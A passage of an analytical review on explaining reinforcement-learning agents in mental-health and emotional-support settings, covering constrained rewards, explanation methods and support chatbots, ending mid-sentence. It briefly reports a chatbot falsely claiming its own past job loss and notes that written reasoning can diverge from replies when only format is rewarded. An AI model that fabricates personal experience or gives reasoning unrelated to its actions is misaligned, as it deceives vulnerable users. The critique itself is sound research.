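The term r_eng scores engagement, r_emo scores how well the action suits the person's emotional state, and the weights w set how much each score counts. Small changes in the weights can reverse a choice. Suppose a lively challenge scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for emotional fit, and a gentle message scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the challenge wins by 0.90 to 0.85. If the weight on emotional fit rises to 0.6, the gentle message wins by 0.94 to 0.92. Keerthana and Gupta suggest that the agent could learn the weights itself, in which case no clinician would have decided how much engagement should count relative to safety.

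They also add a limit on harm. Each action has a cost C, which is high when it is emotionally or ethically inappropriate, and the agent must solve the following problem:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value, and d is the largest total cost that the designers will accept. To train the agent, Keerthana and Gupta turn the limit into a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

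L(π, λ) = E[Σ γᵗ R] − λ(E[Σ γᵗ C] − d)

The agent improves its policy π for the current price. Training then compares the estimated cost Ĉ with the limit and adjusts the price in steps of size η:

λ ← λ + η(Ĉ − d)

If the agent causes more harm than the limit allows, the penalty weight λ rises and harmful actions become less attractive. If the harm stays under the limit, λ falls. The usual version also keeps λ from going below zero, since a negative λ would reward the agent for causing harm, but the published steps leave this out.

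### Does this make the agent interpretable?

In Keerthana and Gupta's design, the emotional part of the state, e, is an embedding, a list of numbers whose individual entries have no agreed meaning. A practitioner could change one entry and see the action change without knowing what change in the person it represents. This casts doubt on Keerthana and Gupta's claim that e helps practitioners understand how emotion influences the policy. The design also allows the emotion model to keep learning alongside the policy. If it does, the numbers may drift towards whatever earns reward, making the label "emotion" less accurate as training goes on.

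Keerthana and Gupta also argue that a constrained objective suits the demands for interpretability and accountability in healthcare. The limit d helps with accountability, since a hospital has to choose a number and can be asked to defend it, but it doesn't make the policy readable. They say that their framework works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, including ones that train large neural networks, and these networks are just as opaque when trained under a limit.

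Their best-founded claim is that the structure lets people inspect which states and actions contribute most to the cost. If the system records C for every decision, an auditor can add it up and find, say, that most of the cost comes from evening messages to people with a recent diagnosis. If C measures harm, this shows where the harm occurs, but not why the agent sent those messages. Safety also enters the calculation twice, through the penalty in the reward and through the cost, so the auditor has to add two terms to find how much even a single violation counts.

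The paper reports no results. Keerthana and Gupta propose a simulation in which a user's emotional state tends to improve when the agent "engages sensitively" and to worsen when it ignores them. They would measure engagement, emotional fit and cost. The simulation could show whether the limit works when sensitivity is assumed to help, but none of these measures would test whether anyone understands the agent better. They also suggest that experts could review whether the agent's suggestions seem appropriate, but this too would assess its actions more than its reasons.

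### What a limit on average harm does to the reasons

Keerthana and Gupta also sketch a world with two states and two actions but don't solve it. A similar one can be solved by hand. Each day, an agent decides whether to message someone. Sending a message earns a reward of 1, but it also has a cost of 1 if the person is in a low state, which happens on 30 per cent of days whatever the agent does. The average daily cost must not exceed 0.1.

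Messages on the other 70 per cent of days have zero cost, so the agent always sends them, which gives an average reward of 0.7 a day. Let p be the probability that it sends a message on a low day. The average daily reward is then 0.7 + 0.3p, and the average daily cost is 0.3p. The average cost must be at most 0.1, so p can be at most one third. The best policy therefore sends a message on each low day with probability one third, for an average reward of 0.8 a day.

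The penalty λ for each message explains the randomness. On a low day, sending a message is worth 1 − λ and sending none is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the agent should always send the message, which exceeds the budget. If λ is above 1, it should never send it, which leaves the budget unused. The two choices are worth the same only when λ = 1, and then the budget alone determines how often the agent sends a message.

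Training can cycle around this point without settling. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.6, and the agent recomputes its best policy each round. At first it messages every day, so its cost is 0.2 over the limit and λ rises by 0.12 a round. After nine rounds λ is 1.08 and the agent stops messaging on low days. Its cost is now 0.1 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.06 a round, to 1.02 and then 0.96, and the agent resumes. From then on it messages on low days in one round out of three. Whenever training stops, the final policy messages on every low day or on none, so the best result requires a deliberate random draw.

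One person may therefore get a message while another in the same low state doesn't. This results from a budget and a random draw, not from any difference between them. "We messaged you because you were having a hard day" would be misleading, since a hard day cuts the chance of a message from certain to one in three. An accurate explanation might be "On days like this we message about one person in three, picked at random, to limit badly timed messages."

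This agent will keep choosing at random indefinitely even though it has nothing left to learn, unlike the epsilon-greedy agent described earlier, which chose at random to learn what helps.

A designer could avoid the lottery in at least two ways. The agent could count low days and message on every third one, which has the same average reward and cost. The person could then learn that they got a message because they'd had two low days without one, though the underlying reason would still be the budget. Or the agent could never message on a low day. That rule earns 0.7 instead of 0.8, an eighth less, but the person may lose nothing if the reward only measures engagement. The rule can also be stated in one sentence, treats people in the same state alike and causes no cost.

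A more serious problem with the average is that the constraint only bounds expected cost, although Keerthana and Gupta write that their formulation guarantees that unsafe actions stay below a threshold. Suppose that "30 per cent of days" describes ten people, three of whom are always in a low state and seven of whom never are. The agent could message one of those three every day and never message the other two. The average cost across the ten people would still be 0.1, even though one person gets a harmful message every day. The average can also hide severity, since a cost of 10 on one day in a hundred gives the same average as a cost of 1 on one day in ten.

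Keerthana and Gupta acknowledge part of this gap, noting that a guarantee of meeting the cost bound with high probability would significantly strengthen their work. To protect individuals, designers would also have to set a limit for each person or forbid certain actions in certain states. A ban is usually easier to explain than a limit.

### Readable actions and an adjustable reward

Huang, Ji and Cheng (2026), in *Intelligent vulnerability assessment system for college students mental health*, claim less for their system and report more results. Their agent monitors students week by week and can keep a student's current risk level, raise it (which they call escalating), lower it or ask for more data. They chose these actions because counselling offices already make such decisions. They simulated 217 students using published statistics from a Dartmouth College study, but no real participants'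 records, then trained the agent on 109 of the simulated students and tested it on the other 108.

The reward penalises the agent for underestimating a student's risk and, less heavily, for overestimating it. The ratio between the two penalties can be adjusted to make the agent more or less cautious.

| Penalty for underestimating risk, relative to overestimating it | Weeks in which the agent escalates | High-risk weeks it misses |
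|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53.6% |
| 4 | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 89.8% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 96.9% | 0.8% |

*Selected results from the simulation by Huang and colleagues.*

An administrator can use this table to see the downsides of a setting. When a student asks why the system flagged them, much of the true answer is also in the table. At a ratio of 16, the agent flags nearly everyone nearly every week, and an explanation that discussed only the student's sleep or phone use would leave that out.

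But people can't predict what the agent will do just by reading the reward. The full reward also includes a penalty for escalating or asking for more data, and a bonus for escalating well before a crisis. When Huang and colleagues removed both and kept only the accuracy term, the average warning time barely changed, from 24.3 to 24.0 weeks, but the share of weeks with an escalation fell from 74 to 19 per cent. The bonus was meant to produce earlier warnings, but it mostly accompanied more escalations.

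They then retrained both versions in a simulation where crises begin suddenly. The agent with the full reward never escalated, while the accuracy-only agent escalated in 46 per cent of weeks. The paper's discussion says the accuracy-only agent escalated less in this simulation too, which contradicts the paper's own figures. Their advice to use the accuracy-only reward by default therefore has weaker support than they suggest. Anyone trying to read the policy would also need to know which simulation the agent was trained in, because the full reward produced an agent that escalated most of the time in one and never in another.

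Huang and colleagues also compared their agent with a simple rule that any counsellor could state. The rule grades every student weekly and raises an alert when the grade is high or severe. It scored 0.949 on a measure of how accurately alerts pick out students about to deteriorate, where 1 is perfect, and the learned policy scored 0.514. The comparison also gives a rough idea of the warning time lost by using the simple rule, which gave 7.1 weeks' warning on average, against 24.3 for the learned policy. Some of that extra warning may come from how often the learned policy escalates, since the comparison doesn't hold the number of false alarms equal. The simple rule isn't fully readable either, because a neural network assigns the grade.

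All these results come from a simulator that has the same basic structure as the agent's model of students. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the results as a check of internal consistency and call for validation on real campus data.

Huang and colleagues are equally careful about interpretability, claiming only that the actions are meaningful to a counselling office and that an administrator can adjust the reward weights. The agent's state has 20 dimensions and includes an embedding from a neural network, so a counsellor who sees "escalate" can't tell whether it came from the student's sleep, their movements around campus or the agent's action the week before. They say their analysis doesn't provide such an explanation, and they leave methods for explaining choices after the fact to future work.

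## How can the choices of an unreadable policy be explained afterwards?

Methods for explaining an opaque policy's choices after the fact fall into five broad families, and each answers a different question.

| Family | Question it answers | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which facts in the state mattered, and how much? | Video games, traffic lights, power grids |
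| Contrasts and counterfactuals | Why this action and not that one? What would have changed it? | Games, navigation tasks, simulated insulin dosing |
| Reward decomposition | Which of its goals did the action serve? | Games, robots working with people |
| Similar past cases | Which earlier cases support the action? | Simulated control tasks, hospital records of oxygen therapy |
| Summaries and maps | What does the policy do overall? | Games, simulated driving, psychotherapy transcripts |

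*Settings of the studies described below and of examples in Saulières's survey.*

Psychotherapy is the only emotional setting in the table. In many of the games, the screen shows the agent nearly everything that matters, but an agent can never observe a person's distress that completely.

### Giving each feature a share of the credit

Feature attribution scores how much each feature of the state contributes to the agent's output. Of the 54 works that Saulières lists under feature importance, 32 use heat maps over images, mostly from Atari games. LIME is one option for a state made up of separate facts. It makes many slightly altered copies of the state, records what the policy does with each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they hold only near the original state.

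A simpler test is to hide one feature at a time, but this can fail when two features give the policy the same information, because hiding either one alone changes nothing. Shapley values avoid this problem by hiding features in every combination. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties together have a majority, so each party, including the smallest, gets a third of the credit.

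For an agent, the features of the state take the place of the parties:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The calculation treats the features as if they became known one at a time. C is the set of features already known when feature i is added, and v(C) is the agent's output when only the features in C are known. The share φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature i is added.

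Shapley values are the only way of dividing a change in the output among the features that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total change. Features that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares, and a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing. If two outputs are added or subtracted, each feature's shares are added or subtracted in the same way.

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three outputs to explain. Behaviour is the probability of an action, outcome is the reward that actually follows, and prediction is the reward the agent expects. The distinction matters even in the message example. One case is the morning after low mood and short sleep, assuming that the four possible states are equally common and the formulas are correct.

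| Output explained | Neither fact known | Both known | Share of low mood | Share of short sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: chance of sending the exercise | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Outcome: mood rating after the agent's choice | 3.63 | 3.90 | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Prediction: mood rating the agent expects | 4.53 | 3.90 | −0.34 | −0.29 |

*Shapley values for the invented example, rounded.*

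Low mood gets all the credit for the behaviour, because the agent sends the exercise after every low day and never after a better one. Short sleep gets a little credit for the outcome, because an agent that knows about it won't suggest an activity on a morning when the activity would go badly. Short sleep gets almost half the credit for the prediction. An app that took its explanation from the last row would tell the person that short sleep mattered nearly as much as low mood, although sleep had no effect on whether they got the exercise.

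This mistake is easy to make because the agent's predictions are often the most convenient numbers to explain. An earlier conference paper by the same three researchers, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), concludes that Shapley values of a value function explain neither an agent's behaviour nor its performance. Beechey and colleagues add that in many earlier applications it was unclear which output was being explained.

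Even the behaviour row can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose 80 per cent of mornings after short sleep also follow a low day. Someone who knows only that sleep was short can now guess that the agent will probably send the exercise. If low days are still half of all days, low mood gets 0.35 of the credit and short sleep gets 0.15, although the policy hasn't changed. The share now measures how much a fact helps someone guess the action, but a reader will probably think it measures how much the fact caused the action.

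The calculation could instead fill in the hidden mood without regard to sleep. The share of short sleep then returns to zero, but when there are more features, this method can run the policy on combinations of values that never occur in real life.

Calculating the shares exactly also takes a lot of computation. Two features have four combinations, but the 20 dimensions of Huang and colleagues' state have more than a million, and each combination needs an average over many states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) therefore train one neural network to estimate what the policy would do with some features hidden and another to estimate the shares directly. They prove that the shares are exact if training finds the best possible solution and the networks are flexible enough. In practice these conditions may not hold. A final correction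 spreads any error in the total equally across the features, so the shares add up correctly even if each one is wrong. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Why this message and not another?

The behaviour shares compare the agent's choice with what it does on average, but the person asking usually has one alternative in mind. On the morning after low mood and short sleep, one person may wonder why the app bothered them at all, and another may wonder why it didn't suggest a walk. We can answer either question by subtracting one action's formula from the other's.

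| Exercise compared with | Starting value | Low mood adds | Short sleep adds | Lead of the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Activity suggestion | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

*Differences between the invented formulas when L = S = 1.*

For the first person, low mood is the whole reason. For the second, short sleep contributes 0.4 to the lead, so the explanation should mention it. If the app always compared its choice with the next best option, which here is sending no message, it would never mention sleep. The app would do better to ask which alternative the person has in mind, or to answer both questions.

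A neural network has no coefficients to subtract, but Shapley values can be subtracted instead. Because of the fourth condition, additivity, each feature's share of the difference between two action values equals the difference between its shares of those values.

A part of the state can contribute to an action's lead without deciding the choice. After a normal night, the exercise would still lead the activity suggestion by 0.3, so the agent would still send the exercise. A counterfactual explanation addresses this by looking for the smallest change to the state that would change the action. In the example, a better mood alone would make the agent send nothing, and the agent would send an activity suggestion only with both a better mood and a normal night.

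A counterfactual explanation is useful to someone who tapped the wrong digit and can correct it, but much less useful to someone with depression, who can't act on "if your mood hadn't been low". Saulières lists five works that generate counterfactual states, and only one looks for a state that could be reached from the present one by taking actions.

When the state is an image or a text, a program has to generate the altered version, and it may produce a state that could never occur. Saulières reproduces an altered screen from the game Ms Pac-Man in which the player's character is missing. Errors in an altered text would be harder to spot. A program meant to remove the anger from a message might also remove the mention of a bereavement, and nobody would know which removal had changed the agent's choice.

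### Splitting the reward into its parts

Reward decomposition explains a choice by what the agent was trying to achieve. The designers divide the reward into named parts, and the agent learns a separate action value for each. Suppose the parts are engagement and emotional fit, as in Keerthana and Gupta's proposal:

Q(s, a) = Q_engagement(s, a) + Q_fit(s, a)

The two parts add up to the whole only if both are calculated for an agent that keeps following its actual policy. The comparison below uses invented numbers.

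| | Engagement | Emotional fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing exercise | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Activity suggestion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Difference | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

The agent expected the activity suggestion to keep the person more engaged, but it chose the exercise because a gain of 0.6 in emotional fit outweighed a loss of 0.4 in engagement. This explains more than the total, which only shows that the exercise scored 0.2 higher. With a dozen parts, the bottom row gets long, so a shorter version keeps only the fewest advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages.

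But the split is only as meaningful as the reward terms. Suppose "emotional fit" is scored by a program that gives high marks to any message with gentle wording. The agent would then have chosen the exercise because of its wording, and the explanation "it suits how you feel" would be wrong even though every number in the table is correct.

A term can also hide a conflict. For example, emotional fit might combine how calming a message is with how encouraging it is. The exercise might score 0.6 and 0.1 on these, and the activity suggestion −0.3 and 0.4. The totals for emotional fit are still 0.7 and 0.1, as in the original table, but the person needs the separate scores to learn that the agent chose the less encouraging message.

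The method also needs a reward made up of several parts. StayWell's agent had only the daily mood rating as its reward, so there was nothing to split. Saulières describes eight works that use reward decomposition to explain actions. In one, a robot working alongside a person chooses between two actions that affect its speed, and the explanation compares the actions on four types of reward. Keerthana and Gupta's untested proposal for an emotional setting has a reward that would suit this method.

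### Comparing two possible futures

Questions about one action are often about what would have happened later. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets the user propose a different action and then plays out both futures. In the main example, an agent takes a long way round a wall to reach its goal. When the user asks why it didn't take the shorter route, the explanation is that the shorter route passes close to some stairs.

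To produce this answer, they train extra models alongside the agent, one for each source of reward, such as the goal or the stairs. Each model estimates how strongly its source influences a given state and action:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The program averages these influences along both routes and describes the largest differences in a sentence. In a user study, people who read these explanations predicted the agent's moves better than people who read other standard types of explanation.

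The formula can make explanations less faithful. Taking the absolute value turns a penalty into a reward, and the maximum is calculated as if the agent will pursue that reward. The estimate for the stairs therefore reflects how easily the agent could reach them, even if it would never go there. Unlike the parts in a strict reward decomposition, these estimates don't add up to the agent's own action value.

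The sentences would also need rewriting before being used in mental health settings. In the paper's example, the agent "fears" falling down the stairs, and someone in distress might take this to mean that the program has feelings.

A second kind of counterfactual is a sequence of actions that would have earned more reward than the agent's own. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a method that changes a series of insulin doses as little as possible while raising the total reward. It can also keep some decisions fixed, such as a set dose when blood glucose falls below a threshold. In tests on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the method found better sequences in 50 to 80 per cent of cases. This can help a clinician find where the agent's dosing falls short, but it doesn't explain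 why the agent chose those doses.

Both methods need a way to simulate what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can replay a game exactly, and simulators of blood glucose are based on decades of physiology research. For a person's mood, the best available substitute is a simulated user, so an explanation such as "a walk would have made you feel worse" could only be as accurate as the simulation.

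### Pointing to similar past cases

Clinicians often justify a decision by referring to earlier patients. Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a controller that works in a similar way. For each decision it takes these steps:

1. A neural network, trained beforehand to predict outcomes, turns the current situation, its history and each candidate action into a list of numbers.
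2. For each candidate, the controller finds a small set of past cases whose lists surround the new one.
3. It gives each case a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to 1 and the weighted average of the cases comes as close as possible to the new situation.
4. It predicts the outcome as the weighted average of what happened in those cases.
5. It discards candidates that the past cases match poorly and picks the one with the best predicted outcome from the rest.

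In the message example, three past mornings might support the breathing exercise, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the person rated those days 4, 4 and 3, the prediction is 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9. The app could then show the person those three mornings.

The cases this explanation shows are the ones that produced the prediction, so strictly speaking it isn't post-hoc. But the method belongs in this section because a reader still can't follow the policy from state to action. The network's measure of similarity comes from learning to predict outcomes. It may represent two mornings with similar lists of numbers because both led to a rating of 4, even though a clinician would attribute one to a bad night and the other to a bereavement.

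Sun and colleagues first tested the controller on a simulated pendulum that it had to keep stable. They varied the physics between runs to imitate how patients differ in their response to treatment.

| Method | Score with 100,000 recorded steps | Score with 600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' controller | −1.39 | −0.60 |
| Single nearest past case | −557 | −513 |
| Average of several nearest cases | −849 | −646 |
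| Opaque method that plans with a learned model | −1.50 | −1.41 |
| Opaque method that learns action values | −4.10 | −15.27 |

*Selected results from the pendulum task. Scores closer to zero are better.*

The controller performed as well as the best opaque method, while copying the nearest cases failed. Much of its success came from the last step, which excludes candidates that past cases match poorly. When Sun and colleagues removed this restriction, the controller's score with 300,000 steps fell from −1.25 to −853.

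Their smallest dataset is still large by mental health standards. All the StayWell participants together could have produced at most about 67,000 days of data, with at most 60 from each person. With so few days to choose from, the three best matches may not be very similar to this morning, and one unusually good day could change the prediction.

A second test used a maze with recorded routes from four expert agents, none of which had gone all the way from start to finish, so the controller had to combine routes from two of them. Sun and colleagues could see which expert's cases it relied on at each point, and it switched experts about halfway. When they added copies of one expert's routes or removed them, the controller's preferred path changed accordingly, and it still usually reached the goal. A clinic could use the same technique to remove cases treated under an outdated guideline without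 training a new model.

Only the third test used real patients' records, which came from more than 6,000 people on the general medicine floor of a large Californian hospital. Clinicians decided whether to use an oxygen therapy device. A version of the controller that imitates clinicians predicted their decisions about as accurately as a neural network did.

In this version, the cases support a weaker claim. The imitating controller doesn't use outcomes, so the explanation can only be "clinicians gave oxygen to patients like this one", with no claim that those patients got better. The original controller does use outcomes, but outcomes alone can't show that the action helped.

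The study did not involve an emotional setting. The method seems well suited to one person's own mornings, since that person can look at the days the app cites and decide whether they were really alike. If the cases came from other patients, the app would have to show enough detail for a meaningful comparison without revealing who those patients were.

### Summarising the whole policy

An auditor who wants to know how an agent behaves in general can't read an explanation of every choice. One solution is to show only the most important moments. HIGHLIGHTS, a method Saulières describes, uses the agent's action values to pick out important states and shows short clips of what happens around them. A common measure of a state's importance is the gap between the values of its best and worst actions.

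In the message example, the gap is 0.7 after low mood and short sleep, 0.5 after a better day and normal sleep, 0.4 after low mood and normal sleep, and 0.2 after a better day and short sleep. A summary of three states would therefore leave out the last one, which affects the night-shift worker, who never gets a message after a better day. Each of those choices makes little difference by itself, so the measure ranks them last, but together they determine what kind of help the person gets.

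One way around this is to let the auditor choose what to look at. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system in which a user describes how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The system translates the description into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded clips for matches. An auditor using a similar tool could ask for weeks in which someone slept badly every night, and would soon notice that no activity suggestions appear.

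Amitai and colleagues tried the system in a driving simulation and in Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Non-experts could understand and write queries. In a second study, participants with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faulty behaviour with the system than with a fixed summary.

The auditor has to think of the right question, though, and can choose only from conditions that a domain expert has put in the menus. The clips show only what the agent did, so the auditor still has to work out why. In a mental health service, each clip would also be part of somebody's record.

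### Maps of a therapy recommender

Only one family of explanation methods has an example from an emotional setting, and it reveals the least about any single choice. Lin and colleagues drew maps of the policies behind their recommender of therapy topics. They used over 950 transcribed sessions covering anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal cases, in which a program that groups texts by vocabulary found seven topics. A therapist would recognise some of them, such as anger, fear and sadness, or practical ways to deal with stress, but others, such as "counts" and "numbers", are harder to imagine as advice.

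Lin and colleagues based the reward on the text of a 36-item questionnaire about the working alliance, not on patients' answers to it. They converted each item and each turn of the conversation into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. These similarities gave three rewards, for agreement on tasks, agreement on goals, and the bond between patient and therapist. A turn could therefore score well because it resembled the wording of the questionnaire.

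They trained three algorithms on each of the three rewards, separately for each condition and for all sessions together, which gave 45 policies. They then drew two kinds of picture for these policies. The first shows the average path of ten successive recommendations on a flat plot where similar topics are close together. The second is a transition matrix, a grid showing how often the policy moves from each topic to each of the others.

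Lin and colleagues concluded from the grids that one algorithm, after training on sessions about depression, tended to move from anger, fear and sadness to play when its reward was agreement on tasks. When the reward was agreement on goals, it stayed with anger, fear and sadness. For suicidal cases, the same algorithm kept returning to ways of dealing with stress when the reward was the bond or agreement on goals.

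The pictures provide some evidence that policies trained on different rewards and patients recommend different sequences of topics. But to show that the reward or the diagnosis caused a particular difference, Lin and colleagues would have to train each policy several times and check that the pattern recurs. The flat plots can also mislead, since an average path may be one that no session followed.

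The policies' low accuracy is a bigger problem. Lin and colleagues measured how often each policy recommended the topic that the real therapist chose next. Picking one of the seven topics at random would be right about 14 per cent of the time, and 38 of the 45 policies did worse. The two depression policies described above matched the therapist in 0.02 and 0.1 per cent of turns.

The best two of the 45 policies reached about 64 per cent, but this may also mean little. The higher figures cluster around 64 and 31 per cent, and eleven of the lower ones are exactly 2.32 per cent. Such clusters could arise if many policies recommended the same topic every time and matched the therapist whenever that topic came up. Lin and colleagues say that all but the best policies gave trivial solutions. They compared the policies only with each other. A comparison with always recommending the most common topic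 would have helped to show whether the best two did any better than that.

A policy's recommendations might be better than therapists' choices where the two differ. But nobody used these recommendations in a session, so there is no evidence in their favour apart from any agreement with therapists.

The labels are unreliable too. Topic 3 is labelled "counts" in the paper's methods but "anger and sadness" in its results, which present it as the topic to focus on for a better bond with patients with schizophrenia. The algorithms named in the text as best for depression and for suicidal cases also don't match the accuracy table.

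Even if the policies were accurate and the labels correct, a transition matrix would show a therapist only that the agent often moves from sadness to play, not what in this patient's last ten turns led to the recommendation or whether changing the subject would help. Lin and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn against over-interpreting it. The warning is especially important for the patterns they report about suicidal patients, which a therapist could easily mistake for clinical advice.

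## Do a support chatbot's stated strategy and reasoning explain its reply?

Some support chatbots name a strategy before they reply, and others write several sentences of reasoning. Unlike the maps of the therapy recommender, this text is about one reply, and people can read it without special training. Whether it explains the reply depends on how developers trained the chatbot and on whether changing the text would change the reply.

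### Emotional support conversation and its eight labels

In an emotional support conversation, a seeker describes a problem and a supporter tries to ease the seeker's distress over several turns. Much of the research uses ESConv, a collection of 1,300 conversations between crowdworkers that comes with eight strategy labels. Wang and colleagues' chatbot, the earlier example of one that picks a strategy, uses these labels and has a planner called straQ*.

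| Strategy label | Stage | Possible reply to "I lost my job and I feel useless" |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Exploration | "What happened at work?" |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Exploration | "So the job is gone, and now you doubt yourself." |
| Reflection of feelings | Comforting | "It sounds as if you feel ashamed." |
| Self-disclosure | Comforting | "I lost a job once too." |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Action | "You've got through hard times before." |
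| Providing suggestions | Action | "Could you call a former colleague this week?" |
| Information | Action | "A job search often takes months." |
| Others | None | "Hello, I'm glad you wrote." |

*Labels and stages from Wang and colleagues; the replies are invented.*

A language model can't truthfully give the fourth reply. *CARE* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model trained on ESConv tells someone who has lost their job that it has been in a similar situation. "Self-disclosure" would be an accurate label for that reply, even though the disclosure is false.

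*CauESC* (2024) defines the task as selecting a strategy and then replying with it. In the notation used so far, with s for everything the system knows about the conversation, a for the strategy and y for the reply, this splits into two parts:

p(a, y | s) = π(a | s) · p(y | a, s)

The planner gives π(a | s), the probability of each strategy. The writer gives p(y | a, s), the probability of each reply given the strategy. The writer also takes the whole conversation as input, so its reply could depend on the conversation and not on the strategy.

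Researchers apply reinforcement learning to support chatbots because support takes more than one turn. In *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues criticised earlier systems for treating each exchange separately and asked which strategies would comfort someone by the end of a conversation.

### Learning what each strategy is worth

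The straQ* planner is a small language model that works with a larger one. It reads a description of the problem, the seeker's emotion, the conversation so far and the latest message, then answers a multiple-choice question about which strategy to use. The score it gives each option serves as that strategy's action value. Training moves the score of the strategy that the supporter used towards this target:

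target = r + γ · (highest action value in the next state)

As in the two-day message example, an agent can choose an option with a lower immediate reward because of what it leads to. The planner may therefore ask a question because it predicts that later turns will go better, but the label "question" doesn't show that reason.

Wang and colleagues trained two versions. For the first, GPT-4 scored the recorded examples from 0 to 5, and those scores became the reward. The second learned from pairs, with the human supporter's strategy as the good example and a randomly chosen different strategy as the bad one.

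| System | Picks the recorded strategy | Crowdworkers' rating of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without a planner | 11.8% | 2.60 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on ESConv | 32.4% | 2.90 |
| straQ* with GPT-4's scores as reward | 41.2% | 3.66 |
| straQ* with imitation as reward | 46.8% | 3.13 |
| Human supporters in ESConv | – | 3.30 |

*Selected results from Wang and colleagues.*

The version that most often chose the same strategy as human supporters got lower ratings than the version trained on GPT-4's scores. Agreement is a crude measure because more than one strategy can suit the same moment. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize ordinary fine-tuning for treating a single recorded reply as the standard.

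Looking ahead also added very little to the planner's agreement with humans. When Wang and colleagues trained it only to predict the recorded label, without long-run values, it picked the human's strategy 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 46.8 per cent when it used those values. This comparison can't show whether looking ahead makes conversations better. The satisfaction ratings are more relevant to that question, but they come from crowdworkers who knew they were scoring, and Wang and colleagues warn that people who need help might judge differently.

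### Rewarding a predicted conversation

Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, drop the fixed list of strategies. Their method, RLFF-ESC, rewards a reply for the conversation that is likely to follow it:

1. The chatbot writes several candidate replies to a recorded conversation.
2. For each candidate, a simulated user answers as the seeker, and the two continue talking.
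3. A third language model, the critic, judges after each exchange whether the seeker's problem is resolved. The simulation stops when it is, or when the turns run out.
4. The candidate receives a reward that depends on the critic's last score and the number of turns.
5. A smaller model learns to predict from the conversation and the reply alone whether that reward will be high or low.
6. The chatbot trains on the smaller model's predictions, and replies that score above the average for the same conversation become more likely.

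The reward in step 4 is

r = (critic's final score + 1 / number of turns) / 2

If the critic gives a score of 1 after two turns, the reward is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The same score after five turns gives 0.60. The chatbot therefore gets a higher reward for resolving a problem quickly, which suits a missed deadline better than a bereavement. If a user feels that the chatbot is hurrying them, the formula might be part of the reason.

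On ESConv, the better of two trained chatbots reached its goal in 41.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 28.5 per cent for the best competing method and 16.9 per cent for the same language model with a standard prompt. Its lead over the best competing method was smaller on a second dataset of conversations written by ChatGPT, where the rates were 32.5 and 30.3 per cent.

GPT-4o played both the seeker and the critic in these tests, so "success" means that GPT-4o judged that the seeker it was playing had got over its problem. Yang and colleagues also asked three annotators with backgrounds in psychology to compare replies in 100 conversations. The annotators preferred RLFF-ESC overall in 74 to 98 per cent of comparisons, depending on the competitor. Their preferences are better evidence about the quality of the replies, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether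 anyone's distress changed.

### Training the written reasoning

RLFF-ESC also writes its reasoning before each reply. In one published example, about a sudden breakup, the model writes that "the patient" may feel rejected and hurt, and sets out a plan to validate those feelings and invite the person to say more. The reply does both. However, training rewarded the reasoning only for being in the right format. The other reward depended on the reply, so reasoning that described a quite different plan, followed by the same reply, could have earned just as much.

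CARE, the system by Zhu and colleagues, checks a little more. Its reasoning has four steps: the situation, what the seeker believes about it, the emotion that results, and a support plan. For the person who lost their job, these might be redundancy, "nobody needs me", shame, and reassurance. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote such chains for the ESConv conversations, and Zhu and colleagues discarded any chain whose plan didn't match the recorded strategy. They trained the chatbot on 8,186 successful examples and kept the remaining 4,573, the hard cases, for reinforcement learning. The reward is all or nothing:

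r = 1 if the format is correct, all four steps appear in order and the plan matches the recorded strategy; otherwise r = 0

The reward depends only on whether a chain ends in the recorded strategy. A chain that labels anger as shame can therefore get the full reward, while one that describes the person perfectly gets nothing if it ends in another sensible strategy. Discarding chains by their endings has the same weakness, because a correct ending doesn't show that the steps before it are true.

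Ji, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE-ED*, reward one of the intermediate steps as well. Their chatbot summarises the situation, names the emotion, picks a strategy, works out how to carry it out, and then replies. The reward is

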